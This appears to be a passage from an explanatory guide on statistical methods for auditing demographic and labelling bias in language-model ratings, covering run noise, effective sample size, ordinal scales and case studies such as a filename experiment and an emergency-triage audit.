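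A placebo is usually a closer comparison than a paraphrase for deviations from an unprompted baseline because, like the demographic cue, it adds information about a person instead of replacing words. The auditor can subtract the average rating with the placebo from the average rating with the group's cue, and the baseline cancels as it does in a group gap. The baseline is still useful for measuring the placebo's deviation, which shows how far irrelevant details move the ratings.

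The placebo details have to be irrelevant. Height is a doubtful choice because a person of 210 cm is probably a man. Favourite colour is also doubtful, since a model may associate it with gender. A random house number is safer, although an address could suggest wealth in some tasks. Using several placebos would show whether one of them has an effect of its own.

Neither control removes the effect of an unusual cue. Writers often mention that a president is Black but seldom that one is White, so "White president" is a rare phrase. *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that in sentiment tests, most models mistook positive or neutral sentences for negative ones more often when the sentences mentioned White people than other groups. The researchers suspect that the rare wording confused the models, but they didn't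 test this directly. A house number or a reworded sentence would not reveal the problem, because the odd wording is in the cue itself. Using several different cues for the same group would be a better check.

### Harm from changes no larger than noise

In the MedQA test, swapping gender changed the smaller model's answer for about 137 of 919 patients. The paraphrase result suggests that most of these changes come from general instability, which is a reason to distrust the model for everyone. A diagnosis that changes because of a patient's gender is still a problem for that patient, even if a paraphrase might have changed it too. But training a model to ignore gender would leave most of the instability in place.

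A bias can also be smaller than paraphrase noise and still matter, because noise partly averages out over many people while a consistent bias doesn't. Suppose the cue in the earlier example lowers scores by 0.15 points, amid scatter of 0.5 points. If applicants' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point and an employer interviews the top 10 percent, only 7.6 percent of a group whose scores are 0.15 points lower will be above the same cut-off. About a quarter of the group's members who would have got an interview lose it.

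Yang and colleagues say their method measures whether a model is especially sensitive to an attribute, but not whether its use of that attribute is appropriate. They don't claim that a null result makes a model safe to use. They recommend estimating the signed effect when auditors suspect a bias in a particular direction.

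## Repeated ratings of the same item

A language model can rate the same item differently from one run to the next, because it usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it calculates. An auditor can measure this run noise by sending an identical prompt many times. Repeats are easy to collect and need no new items, but they can make a result look more precise than it is.

### What repeated runs measure

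Suppose a model rates one résumé 3, 4, 3, 3 and 4 in five identical runs. The average is 3.4 and the standard deviation is 0.55, so the standard error is about 0.25. The standard error indicates how far 3.4 may be from the average over infinitely many runs with the same résumé, instruction and model. It doesn't measure how ratings would vary across other résumés, other wordings or the next version of the model, because none of these changed between runs.

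Repeated runs also provide a noise floor for flip rates. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which Bellibatlu and colleagues re-ran unchanged prompts on a clinical agent, a model that chooses what to do for a patient. The agent changed its action in 8.7 percent of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for caution with controlled substances such as opioids. A flip rate of 10 percent between Black and White patients would be below the noise floor for controlled substances but far above it for intensive care.

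### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a Qwen model asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

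The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects that order. The answer to a prompt can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When the researchers used software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test the fixed order took 42 seconds instead of 26. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens.

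These rounding differences are tiny and, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), change the output only when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. A one-number rating has very few opportunities for a near tie compared with a 1,000-token answer, so ratings at temperature 0 tend to be stable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94 percent of items the same score in all three runs. Aljohani and colleagues tested stability before their triage audit and found seven models perfectly repeatable. They dropped another, MedGemma-4B-PT, because its ratings agreed exactly only 3.7 percent of the time.

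A rating can be perfectly repeatable even when the model assigns nearly the same probability to another rating. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that temperature 0 hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 51 percent to a rating of 3 and 49 percent to a rating of 4. At temperature 0 it answers 3 every time. If an identity cue moves two percentage points from 3 to 4, it answers 4 every time. At temperature 1, where the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, the average rating would rise by only 0.02. Over many items, such jumps roughly balance the cases in which the probabilities shift but the answer stays the same. With few items, a single jump can dominate the deviation score.

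### Popov's filename experiment

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) used a very large number of repeats to test whether a document's filename affects its score. Popov, an economist at Cardiff University, took four of his own texts that had never been online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a model answer to an exam question, and part of a popular book. He chose texts that were not very good to leave room for higher scores.

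Each text appeared under six filenames. "Document.md" named no author and served as the unprompted baseline. The other five added "from Sergey", "from Chen", "from ChatGPT", "from Claude" or "from Gemini". Three models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, rated the quality of the writing from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. Popov put the filename in the text of the prompt because the service being used cut off the names of uploaded files.

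Popov calculated the number of runs from a pilot with a different model, in which scores for the same text and filename had a standard deviation of 0.536. He wanted a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points at the 5 percent significance threshold. For a comparison of two filenames, such as Chen and Sergey, this requires

$$N = \frac{2 \times 0.536^2 \times (1.96 + 1.28)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 604$$

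ratings per filename, where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 1.28 from the desired power. Dividing by four texts gives about 151 runs, and Popov used 152. The whole experiment took 10,944 calls and cost about $36.

The models' scores all fell between 2.5 and 6.8, less than half of the scale, and three values (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) made up 76 percent of Claude's scores. An average difference of 0.1 therefore means that some scores changed a lot and most did not change at all. Scores varied less between runs than in the pilot. For Gemini, the published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.28.

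The same file scored higher with a person's name than without one. Popov reports Chen's score relative to Sergey's and relative to the average of Sergey's and the neutral filename's. Readers can calculate each name's deviation score from these two results.

| Model | Deviation, Sergey | Deviation, Chen | Gap, Chen minus Sergey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | −0.050 |
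| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.053 |

All six deviations are positive, so most of the effect comes from adding any person's name. An auditor who compared only Chen with the baseline might conclude that the models favour Chinese names, even though two of the three models scored Chen slightly below Sergey.

### Two standard errors for one gap

Popov gives the Gemini gap of −0.053 a standard error of 0.016 and a p-value of 0.003, which looks like good evidence of a small bias against Chen. The results for each text are much less consistent. (The deviations below come from rounded figures and may be off by 0.02.)

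| Text | Deviation, Sergey | Deviation, Chen | Gap, Chen minus Sergey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | +0.10 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Book | +0.24 | −0.11 | −0.35 |
| Chess | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | −0.14 | +0.10 | +0.24 |
| Mean | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.05 |

Treating the four texts as a sample of texts gives a standard error of 0.12, almost eight times the published one. This is the standard deviation of the four gaps, 0.246, divided by the square root of four. The resulting 95 percent confidence interval is −0.44 to +0.34, compared with −0.08 to −0.02 using the published standard error. This calculation uses Popov's published table but is not in his paper.

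Both standard errors are correct. The published 0.016 estimates how much the average gap would change if someone repeated the experiment with the same four texts, and it supports the claim that Gemini scores these texts slightly lower on average under Chen's name. The 0.12 estimates how much the gap might change with four other texts of the same kind. Judged by that standard error, the experiment provides no evidence about which name Gemini favours in general.

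The figure of 0.12 is rough, because Popov didn't draw the texts at random and four values give only an imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. The true spread could plausibly be anywhere from just over half the estimate to almost four times the estimate. Popov notes that he had too few texts to cluster the standard errors, the usual way to allow for differences between texts. He reports the results for each text and stresses that the bias depends on the text.

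The contrast is even greater for the effect of Claude's own name on its ratings. Files labelled "from Claude" scored 0.099 lower on average than files labelled with a rival model, with a standard error of 0.020. The differences for the four texts were −0.09, −0.56, −0.49 and +0.75. Treating the texts as a sample gives a standard error of 0.30, three times the size of the effect.

Comparing filenames on the same text removes the effect of how high that text scores overall, so the 1.9-point difference between Claude's average scores for its best and worst texts doesn't affect the gap between two names. It doesn't remove item-by-group variation, which is how much that gap differs from text to text. For Gemini, this variation accounts for about 98 percent of the variance among the four gaps, and run noise accounts for the other 2 percent. Even unlimited runs on the same texts would lower the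 standard error only from 0.123 to 0.122. Popov's power calculation had no term for item-by-group variation, so it treated 152 runs on each of four texts as equivalent to one run on each of 608 texts.

### Ninety texts with twelve runs each

Popov's follow-up study used more texts and fewer runs. He wrote 30 briefs, ten for each of three genres, and had three models write a text for each brief. The same three judges then each scored the 90 texts 12 times under each of eight filenames, including two new ones, "from Catherine" and the version number "v2". The 25,920 ratings cost about $48.

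The planned tests compared AI labels with human names, not Chen with Sergey. All three judges scored files with an AI label 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than files with a person's name. GPT and Gemini did so for all 30 briefs, and Claude did so for 26. Gemini's standard error was 0.010. It was calculated from the differences between briefs, so it also includes variation in the effect across topics.

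Claude scored AI labels about 0.02 points higher than human names on Popov's own four texts (again derived from his published results), but 0.12 points lower on the 90 new texts. The difference may have reversed because models wrote the new texts, or because four texts were too few to establish its direction.

The additional texts also gave a much more precise estimate of how much label effects depend on the text. For Claude, only 18 percent of the variance in label effects was the same across texts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 26 percent. The four original texts had given an estimate of 19 percent, but with an interval from 10 to 88 percent. For GPT and Gemini, a little over 60 percent was the same across texts.

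### Effective sample size

The effective sample size converts repeated ratings of the same items into an equivalent number of ratings of different items. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two ratings of the same item. It equals the share of the variance in ratings that comes from lasting differences between items, with run noise making up the rest. Averaging $N$ ratings of an item divides the run noise by $N$ but leaves the lasting part unchanged, so those ratings are worth

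$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ratings. If $\rho$ is 0.8, ten ratings of one item are worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2. As $N$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, in this case 1.25. The more consistent a model is, the less its repeats are worth. A model that always gives the same rating has a $\rho$ of 1, and a thousand runs contain no more information than one.

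*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025, revised 2026) measured this correlation in seven open-weight models. Each model rated every item ten times at temperature 0.7, deciding whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. On the 150 items of the main test set, $\rho$ was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and prompt, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the model with the least correlated ratings, doubling the number of ratings to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89. Across all the settings tested, treating ten ratings as independent typically made the standard error 2.7 times too small.

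These were yes-or-no judgements, and Zhang and Martinez don't claim that the figures apply to other tasks. Some models are noisier on rating scales. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), run noise made up 44.7 percent of the variance in scores from two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), two GPT-4o-mini ratings of the same paper correlated at only 0.42. Even at that correlation, five ratings would count as only 1.9 independent ratings, and no number of them could count as more than 2.4.

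For deviation scores and group gaps, the relevant correlation is between repeated differences, not between repeated ratings. It is usually lower, because subtraction removes the item's level, the main reason why ratings of the same item resemble each other. If each run under one name is paired with a run under the other, the correlation is

$$\rho_d = \frac{\text{item-by-group variance of the gap}}{\text{item-by-group variance of the gap} + 2\sigma^2},$$

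where $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation of run noise. For the gap between Chen and Sergey in Gemini, this gives about 0.06/(0.06 + 0.16), or 0.28. Popov's 152 runs per text were therefore worth about 3.6 independent differences, and the four texts together about 14. Repeats are worth more in this case than in Zhang and Martinez's data, but 14 is still far from 608.

### More items or more runs

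Popov could have split the roughly 600 calls per filename between texts and runs in many ways. The table gives the estimated standard error of the Gemini gap for texts in general under different splits, based on the run noise and the variation between texts in his experiment.

| Texts | Runs per text | Calls per filename | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 152 | 608 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 12 | 600 | 0.04 |
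| 152 | 4 | 608 | 0.03 |
| 608 | 1 | 608 | 0.02 |

Extra runs on the same item reduce only run noise, so if calls are the only cost, the most precise design is always to run as many items as possible once each. Repeats make sense when items are scarce or expensive, for example when clinicians have to write them. An auditor also needs at least two runs on some items to estimate the noise floor.

Messing found the same with real data from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when estimating models' accuracy on the whole test from a limited number of calls. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a design that first added new questions and then, once these ran out, new wordings of the prompt. Much of this difference arises because three runs per question leave a third as many questions, which increases the error by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$,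 or about 1.7, if run noise is negligible.

Repeats can help more when two models are compared on the same items. Wang made this kind of comparison on the coding test HumanEval, and averaging many answers at least halved the standard error. The difficulty of each problem cancelled, so most of the remaining error was run noise. Messing estimated accuracy itself, so the differences between questions still contributed to the error. An audit that subtracts a baseline is closer to Wang's case, so a few repeats can be worthwhile when item-by-group variation is small.

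Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion (2026), in *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*, used many more repeats. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, rate one photograph of a lecture board 5,000 times on a scale from 1 to 10. For readability, it gave a 9 in 4,324 runs and an 8 in the other 676. The researchers then drew random subsets of these runs and checked how much the average varied. They judged that runs beyond about 50 added very little, and used 50 for every image in the study.

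The standard error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so the curve flattens gradually, with no special change at 50 runs. How many runs to use depends on the precision needed. The 5,000 readability scores have a standard deviation of 0.34, which gives a standard error of 0.11 after 10 runs and 0.05 after 50. That precision could be useful to a lecturer who wants a score for one particular board.

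The study's main question was whether courses with more readable boards get better student evaluations. The study had 2,645 images and more than 130,000 ratings, but only 56 courses. The correlation between readability and students' ratings of clarity was 0.43, and with 56 courses its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.63. Extra runs hardly narrow that interval, because each course had 47 images on average, and even a single run per image would have left only about 0.05 points of run noise in a course's average if the other images were as stable as the one tested.

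Stable ratings can also differ from people's. On 100 of the images, Claude's average readability scores correlated at 0.29 with the average of four human raters. The human raters agreed more with each other, with an average correlation of 0.45 between each rater and the other three.

### Generalizability theory

Auditors also choose a model and a wording for the instruction, and other reasonable choices might have given different results. They can use generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate how much each of these choices contributes to the variation in scores, and then to predict how reliable the scores would be with more wordings, models or runs.

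Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains the method with simulated data, so the numbers illustrate the calculation and do not describe any real model. In the example, three models rate 120 emails by learners of English for appropriateness on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model uses four wordings of the same instructions, with five runs for each, which makes 7,200 ratings. The variance has these main parts:

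| Source of variance | Size |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between emails | 1.089 |
| Models rank the emails differently | 0.154 |
| Wordings rank the emails differently | 0.052 |
| Rankings depend on the combination of model and wording | 0.072 |
| Run noise | 0.108 |

The usual check is to repeat one wording with one model. Only run noise then counts as error, because the model and the wording stay the same. The agreement between runs is

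$$\frac{1.089 + 0.154 + 0.052 + 0.072}{1.089 + 0.154 + 0.052 + 0.072 + 0.108} = 0.93.$$

If another researcher could equally well have used a different model and wording, only the differences between emails count as signal. The generalizability coefficient is then

$$\frac{1.089}{1.089 + 0.154 + 0.052 + 0.072 + 0.108} = 0.74.$$

Five runs instead of one would raise this coefficient only to 0.78, because they reduce only the last term. Four calls divided between two models and two wordings would raise it to 0.88. Reaching 0.93 takes about three wordings with each of three models. Lowering the temperature, like adding runs, makes one configuration more consistent but leaves the disagreements between models and wordings unchanged.

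A high coefficient doesn't show that the ratings are fair. Kishore built a bias towards longer emails into all three simulated models. Because the models shared the bias, the calculation counted it as a real difference between emails. The bias appeared only in a direct test of whether the models rewarded length more than human raters did.

A bias audit should apply the method to differences from the baseline rather than to the ratings themselves. If one model scores every résumé 0.3 points higher than another, that offset doesn't affect its deviation scores. The audit should test whether the effect of the cue changes with the model, the wording or how the item is given to the model.

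Popov found a large change of this last kind in a small exploratory test with one text and Claude Sonnet. With the text in a prompt sent through the original service, the label "from Claude" raised the average score from 3.56 to 4.25. In Claude's own software, the label made almost no difference when the text was in the prompt (5.57 and 5.58), and lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49 when the text was in an uploaded file. Repeated runs in only one of these setups would have given a precise estimate of the label's effect that another setup contradicted.

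*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve models score 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each at temperature 0.7. Run noise accounted for 7.8 percent of the variance, differences in how strict the models were for 16.7 percent, and disagreements between models about particular essays for 14.3 percent. Much of the run noise came from the temperature setting. At temperature 0 it fell by 38 to 100 percent, depending on the model.

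A set of repeats also uses only one version of the model. In Sunkavalli's data, the change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points on average. An auditor who compared new ratings from version 4.6 with a stored baseline from 4.5 could find a deviation of about that size for every group. Scoring 20 essays with both the old and new versions was enough to detect four of the study's five version changes with at least 86 percent power. The smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

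## Reading small differences on a five-point scale

A deviation score of +0.05 may be hard to interpret even if it replicates across new items and runs. With whole-number ratings, the score means that upward steps outnumbered downward steps by five in every 100 ratings. Five ratings could have risen one step while the other 95 stayed the same, or 25 could have risen one step while 20 fell one step.

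### From points to decisions

People often use ratings to make decisions, such as interviewing every applicant rated 4 or higher. How much a small difference affects those decisions depends on where on the scale the ratings moved. Suppose 30 percent of group A's applicants reach the cut-off, and group B's ratings are the same except that 10 percent of them are one step higher. The table shows two ways this could happen.

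| Share of ratings | Group A | Group B, some 3s become 4s | Group B, some 1s become 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 85% | 85% | 95% |
| 3 or higher | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 or higher | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average rating | 2.85 | 2.95 | 2.95 |

Both changes add 0.10 to the average. If the 1s become 2s, no decision changes. If the 3s become 4s, 40 percent of group B get an interview, compared with 30 percent of group A, a ratio of 0.75. US hiring guidelines generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence that a selection procedure harms the group with the lower rate.

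The average on a five-point scale equals 1 plus the four shares in the table. A deviation score is therefore the sum of the changes in those shares:

$$D_g = \sum_{k=2}^{5}\left[P_g(r \ge k) - P_0(r \ge k)\right],$$

where $P_g(r \ge k)$ is the share of ratings at or above $k$ with the cue and $P_0(r \ge k)$ is the share without it. An employer with a cut-off at 4 uses only one of the four terms, so an auditor who knows the cut-off should report the change there as well as the average.

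The share of people who pass also matters. If 30 percent of group A pass, group B's rate must exceed 37.5 percent to breach the guideline, so more than 7.5 percent of group B's ratings would have to cross the cut-off. If 5 percent pass, the limit is 6.25 percent, and raising group B's average rating by little more than 0.01 could be enough. If 80 percent pass, group B's rate could be 10 percentage points higher and still be within the guideline, with a ratio of 0.89.

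When a model answers only yes or no, the difference between two groups' averages is the difference in their pass rates. This is still a net figure, because decisions favoring one group offset decisions favoring the other. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back invented applicants for real US job advertisements. The applications in each of the 24,024 pairs differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, preferred the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. It treated the two applicants differently in 5.8 percent of pairs, but the net gap was 2.12 percentage points. That gap would breach the four-fifths guideline only if fewer than 10.6 percent of applicants with white names got a callback.

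None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 percentage points, in Llama 3.1 8B, which made different decisions for the two names in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. These figures imply that it preferred the Black name in about 2,180 pairs and the white name in about 1,460.

### Ordered categories, unused values and ceilings

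*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that averaging ratings assumes the steps on the scale are equal. The step from 4 to 5 may mark a much larger difference than the step from 1 to 2, either in how a model uses the scale or for the people who use its ratings. Suppose a cue moves 10 percent of ratings from 4 to 5 and 12 percent from 2 to 1. The deviation score is −0.02 with equal steps, but +0.08 if the top step counts double. The sign can depend on the spacing only when the cue raises the share of ratings at or above some cut-offs and lowers it at others. If the shares at or above 2, 3, 4 and 5 all rise, the average rises however the auditor spaces the categories.

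Models also tend to use only part of the scale, as Popov's judges did. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. On the 15 essays that human examiners also cross-graded, it gave only two scores, 3.5 and 7.5. Moving one essay between those scores, a difference of four points, would change the average of 80 essays by 0.05.

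Many models give most of their ratings near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate pairs of chatbot responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. On a scale from 1 to 10, two of the models averaged between 7 and 8 even for the worse responses. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave both responses the same rating in 42.5 percent of pairs. The ten-point scale captured smaller differences, reducing ties to 27.1 percent, but it also added noise, and the share of pairs in which Llama rated the worse response higher rose from 7.4 to 11.7 percent.

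When many baseline ratings are already at the top of the scale, favouritism is harder to detect than hostility. Suppose 60 percent of baseline ratings are 5 and none is 1. A cue that lowers a random quarter of ratings by one step gives a deviation score of −0.25, but a cue that pushes a random quarter up by one step gives only +0.10, because ratings of 5 can't rise. A cue that only makes the ratings more erratic will also lower the average, since ratings of 5 can only move down.

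Some models give the highest rating almost every time. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models about a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept silent. Depending on the model, between 45 and 71 percent of responses gave the maximum of 6 on all three questions about the doctor's sense of duty. In two of the four versions of the story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined duty score was always at the maximum, so no cue could have raised it.

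How much of a rating scale a model uses depends on the model and the task. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models scored most solutions to maths problems near 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS models used a broad part of the scale for the same solutions. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) deals with clinical scoring, where models avoid both ends of the scale. An auditor should therefore plot the baseline ratings before choosing a scale or a statistical test.

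### Ordinal regression and expected ratings

Ordinal regression uses the order of the ratings without assuming equal steps. In the version that *Knowing When to Stop* describes, each rating reflects a hidden continuous score, which four thresholds divide into five categories. With a cue for group $g$, the log-odds that item $i$ gets a rating of at least $k$ are

$$\log\frac{P(r_{i,g} \ge k)}{P(r_{i,g} < k)} = \alpha_i + \delta_g - \theta_k,$$

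where $\alpha_i$ is the item's level, $\theta_k$ is the threshold for rating $k$, and $\delta_g$ is the effect of the cue.

A single number, $\delta_g$, then shifts the pass rate at every cut-off. If $\delta_g$ is 0.15, it multiplies the odds at each cut-off by 1.16. For group A's ratings in the table, ignoring differences between items, this raises the share rated 4 or higher from 30 to 33.2 percent and the average by 0.10. The average rose by the same amount in the two earlier cases, but the selection ratio is now 0.90. An average difference of 0.10 can therefore occur with selection ratios of 0.75, 0.90 or 1, depending on where on the scale the ratings moved.

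The method's main weakness is its assumption that the cue multiplies the odds equally at every cut-off. Both changes in the table violate this assumption, because each affects only one cut-off. An auditor can check the assumption by estimating the effect separately at each cut-off, but this takes more data. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that when a model answers only 3, 4 or 5, only two of its four thresholds can be estimated, so they are hard to compare with those of a model that uses the full scale. Few readers can easily interpret a log-odds of 0.15, so a report should convert it back into pass rates.

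Another remedy is to replace the single rating with the expected rating that Occhipinti and colleagues used for the Reddit comment. If the model assigns probability $p_k$ to the answer $k$, the expected rating is

$$\hat{r} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k.$$

Suppose a cue lowers the probability of a 5 from 90 to 80 percent and raises the probability of a 4 from 10 to 20 percent. The most likely rating is still 5, but the expected rating falls from 4.9 to 4.8. Instead of relying on the average, the auditor can also use these probabilities to calculate the chance of a rating at or above any cut-off.

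Expected ratings usually agree better with reference judgements. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), they were more accurate than the single most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. Girrbach and colleagues found them up to 5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary ratings on a ten-point scale. But the probabilities from one model, Qwen3 14B, were poorly calibrated, and Prometheus, a model trained to grade responses, failed completely because it didn't follow the prompt.

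The method also requires access to the probabilities, which some providers don't give. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) mentions a commercial service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens. Twenty tokens are normally enough for a scale from 1 to 5 but could leave out much of a scale from 0 to 100.

Models that reason before they answer pose a harder problem. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that such a model reaches its verdict while reasoning, so the token that states the verdict only copies it. That token's probability will be close to 1 even if the model could easily have reached another verdict. Asking for the rating without any reasoning avoids this, but the audit then tests the model in a mode its users may never choose. The alternative is to average the ratings from many separate runs with reasoning, which takes far more compute.

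### The divisor in a standardized effect

Researchers often divide a difference by a standard deviation to compare results from different scales. This ratio is called Cohen's d, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In a rating audit, however, researchers could divide by any of several standard deviations.

Girrbach and colleagues list seven sets of ratings on scales from 1 to 5, one of which has a standard deviation of 1.32. Dividing a difference of 0.047 points by that standard deviation gives 0.04, far below the threshold for a small effect. If the auditor instead divides by run noise of 0.1 points, the same difference becomes 0.47, almost a medium effect, even though no rating or decision has changed.

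The first figure compares the cue's effect with the differences between items, so it suggests how often the cue could change the order of two applicants. The second compares the effect with the variation between identical runs, which shows how easy it is to detect, but even an effect that is very easy to detect can be too small to alter any decision.

A third option is to divide the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, which gives an effect size called $d_z$. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), five models scored 60 Japanese résumés from 1 to 10 under men's and women's names. The models scored candidates with women's names 0.162 points higher on average, which equals 0.07 points on a five-point scale. The reported $d_z$ was 0.219, so the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 0.74 points on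 the original scale.

If ratings in both conditions have the standard deviation $s$, and the two ratings of the same item have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the differences is

$$s_d = s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, $s_d$ is 0.45 times $s$, which makes $d_z$ 2.2 times as large as Cohen's d. With a correlation of 0.98, $d_z$ is five times as large as Cohen's d. A model that rates the same item very consistently therefore has a larger $d_z$ than a less consistent model with the same bias in points.

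Models that use little of the scale can have large standardized effects because the difference is divided by a small standard deviation. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) measured personality scores on a scale from 1 to 5. The typical standard deviation within each sex was 0.19 for Gemini in Korean and 0.40 for DeepSeek in Japanese. A difference of 0.047 points would be 0.25 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.12 for DeepSeek.

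Lowering the temperature also inflates standardized effects when the divisor includes run noise, because it shrinks that noise. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) repeated psychology experiments with models in place of people. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 standardized effects exceeded 4, and the largest was 21.6. No effect exceeded 2 in Many Labs, the project that had replicated these experiments with people. An audit should therefore report the difference in rating points first, and name the divisor if it adds a standardized effect.

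### EQUITRIAGE

Averages and flip rates lead to very different conclusions in a large audit of emergency care. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave five models 9,368 patient descriptions with invented first names, based on 9,327 real visits to a Boston emergency department. All but 22 also had a second version with the opposite gender and a new name, making 18,714 in all. The models rated the urgency of each at temperature 0 under four prompts, using the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

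The study has no unprompted baseline, so its results are differences between the ratings for women and men. The table shows how often the two versions of a patient received different ratings under the standard prompt. The three middle columns are calculated from the published flip rates and the ratio of changes in one direction to changes in the other.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Net | Flip rate without demographics |
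|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | +0.5 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | +1.7 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | +4.4 | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 | 63.5% |

Nemotron changed its rating for 43.8 percent of patients, but nearly as many changes went one way as the other. If every change was a single level, its average ratings for women and men differed by only 0.02 levels. DeepSeek changed 12.0 percent of ratings, but its average gap would be 0.04 levels, more than twice as large. Looking only at averages would hide Nemotron's instability, while looking only at flip rates would make it seem by far the most biased of the five models.

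DeepSeek's average gap was only 0.04 levels, but its changes were concentrated in some kinds of patient. In pairs with chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent 91 times and the man less urgent 10 times. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Gemini rated women less urgent than men about twice as often as the reverse among patients aged 65 and over, but slightly less often than the reverse among those under 45.

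DeepSeek's gap was also modest when the ratings were split at a cut-off. The shares of women and men it placed in the two most urgent levels differed by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for Nemotron. All five models were within the limit of 5 percentage points that Young and Matthews had set in advance as acceptable.

One study concluded that all five models it tested were sensitive to gender, because every flip rate was far above a noise floor of 0.4 percent. The researchers measured that floor by having Gemini rate 500 patients twice with identical prompts. Two of the 499 valid pairs differed, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.4 percent. But they didn't repeat the test with the other four models, and they ran it through a different online service from the main experiment.

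The last column of the table gives a noise floor for each model. For this column, the researchers removed the name, age and gender and replaced "he" and "she" with "they", which should make the two versions of each patient identical. Nemotron still rated them differently 63.5 percent of the time. The flip rates of DeepSeek and Mistral were about the same as when the demographic details were included. The flip rates of these three models are therefore not evidence that they are sensitive to gender. The comparison isn't exact, because missing ages may make the models less certain, but these noise floors fit the data better than a floor of 0.4 percent.

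According to Young and Matthews, removing the details helped some models and made others worse. For Nemotron, random variation between runs is a simpler explanation.

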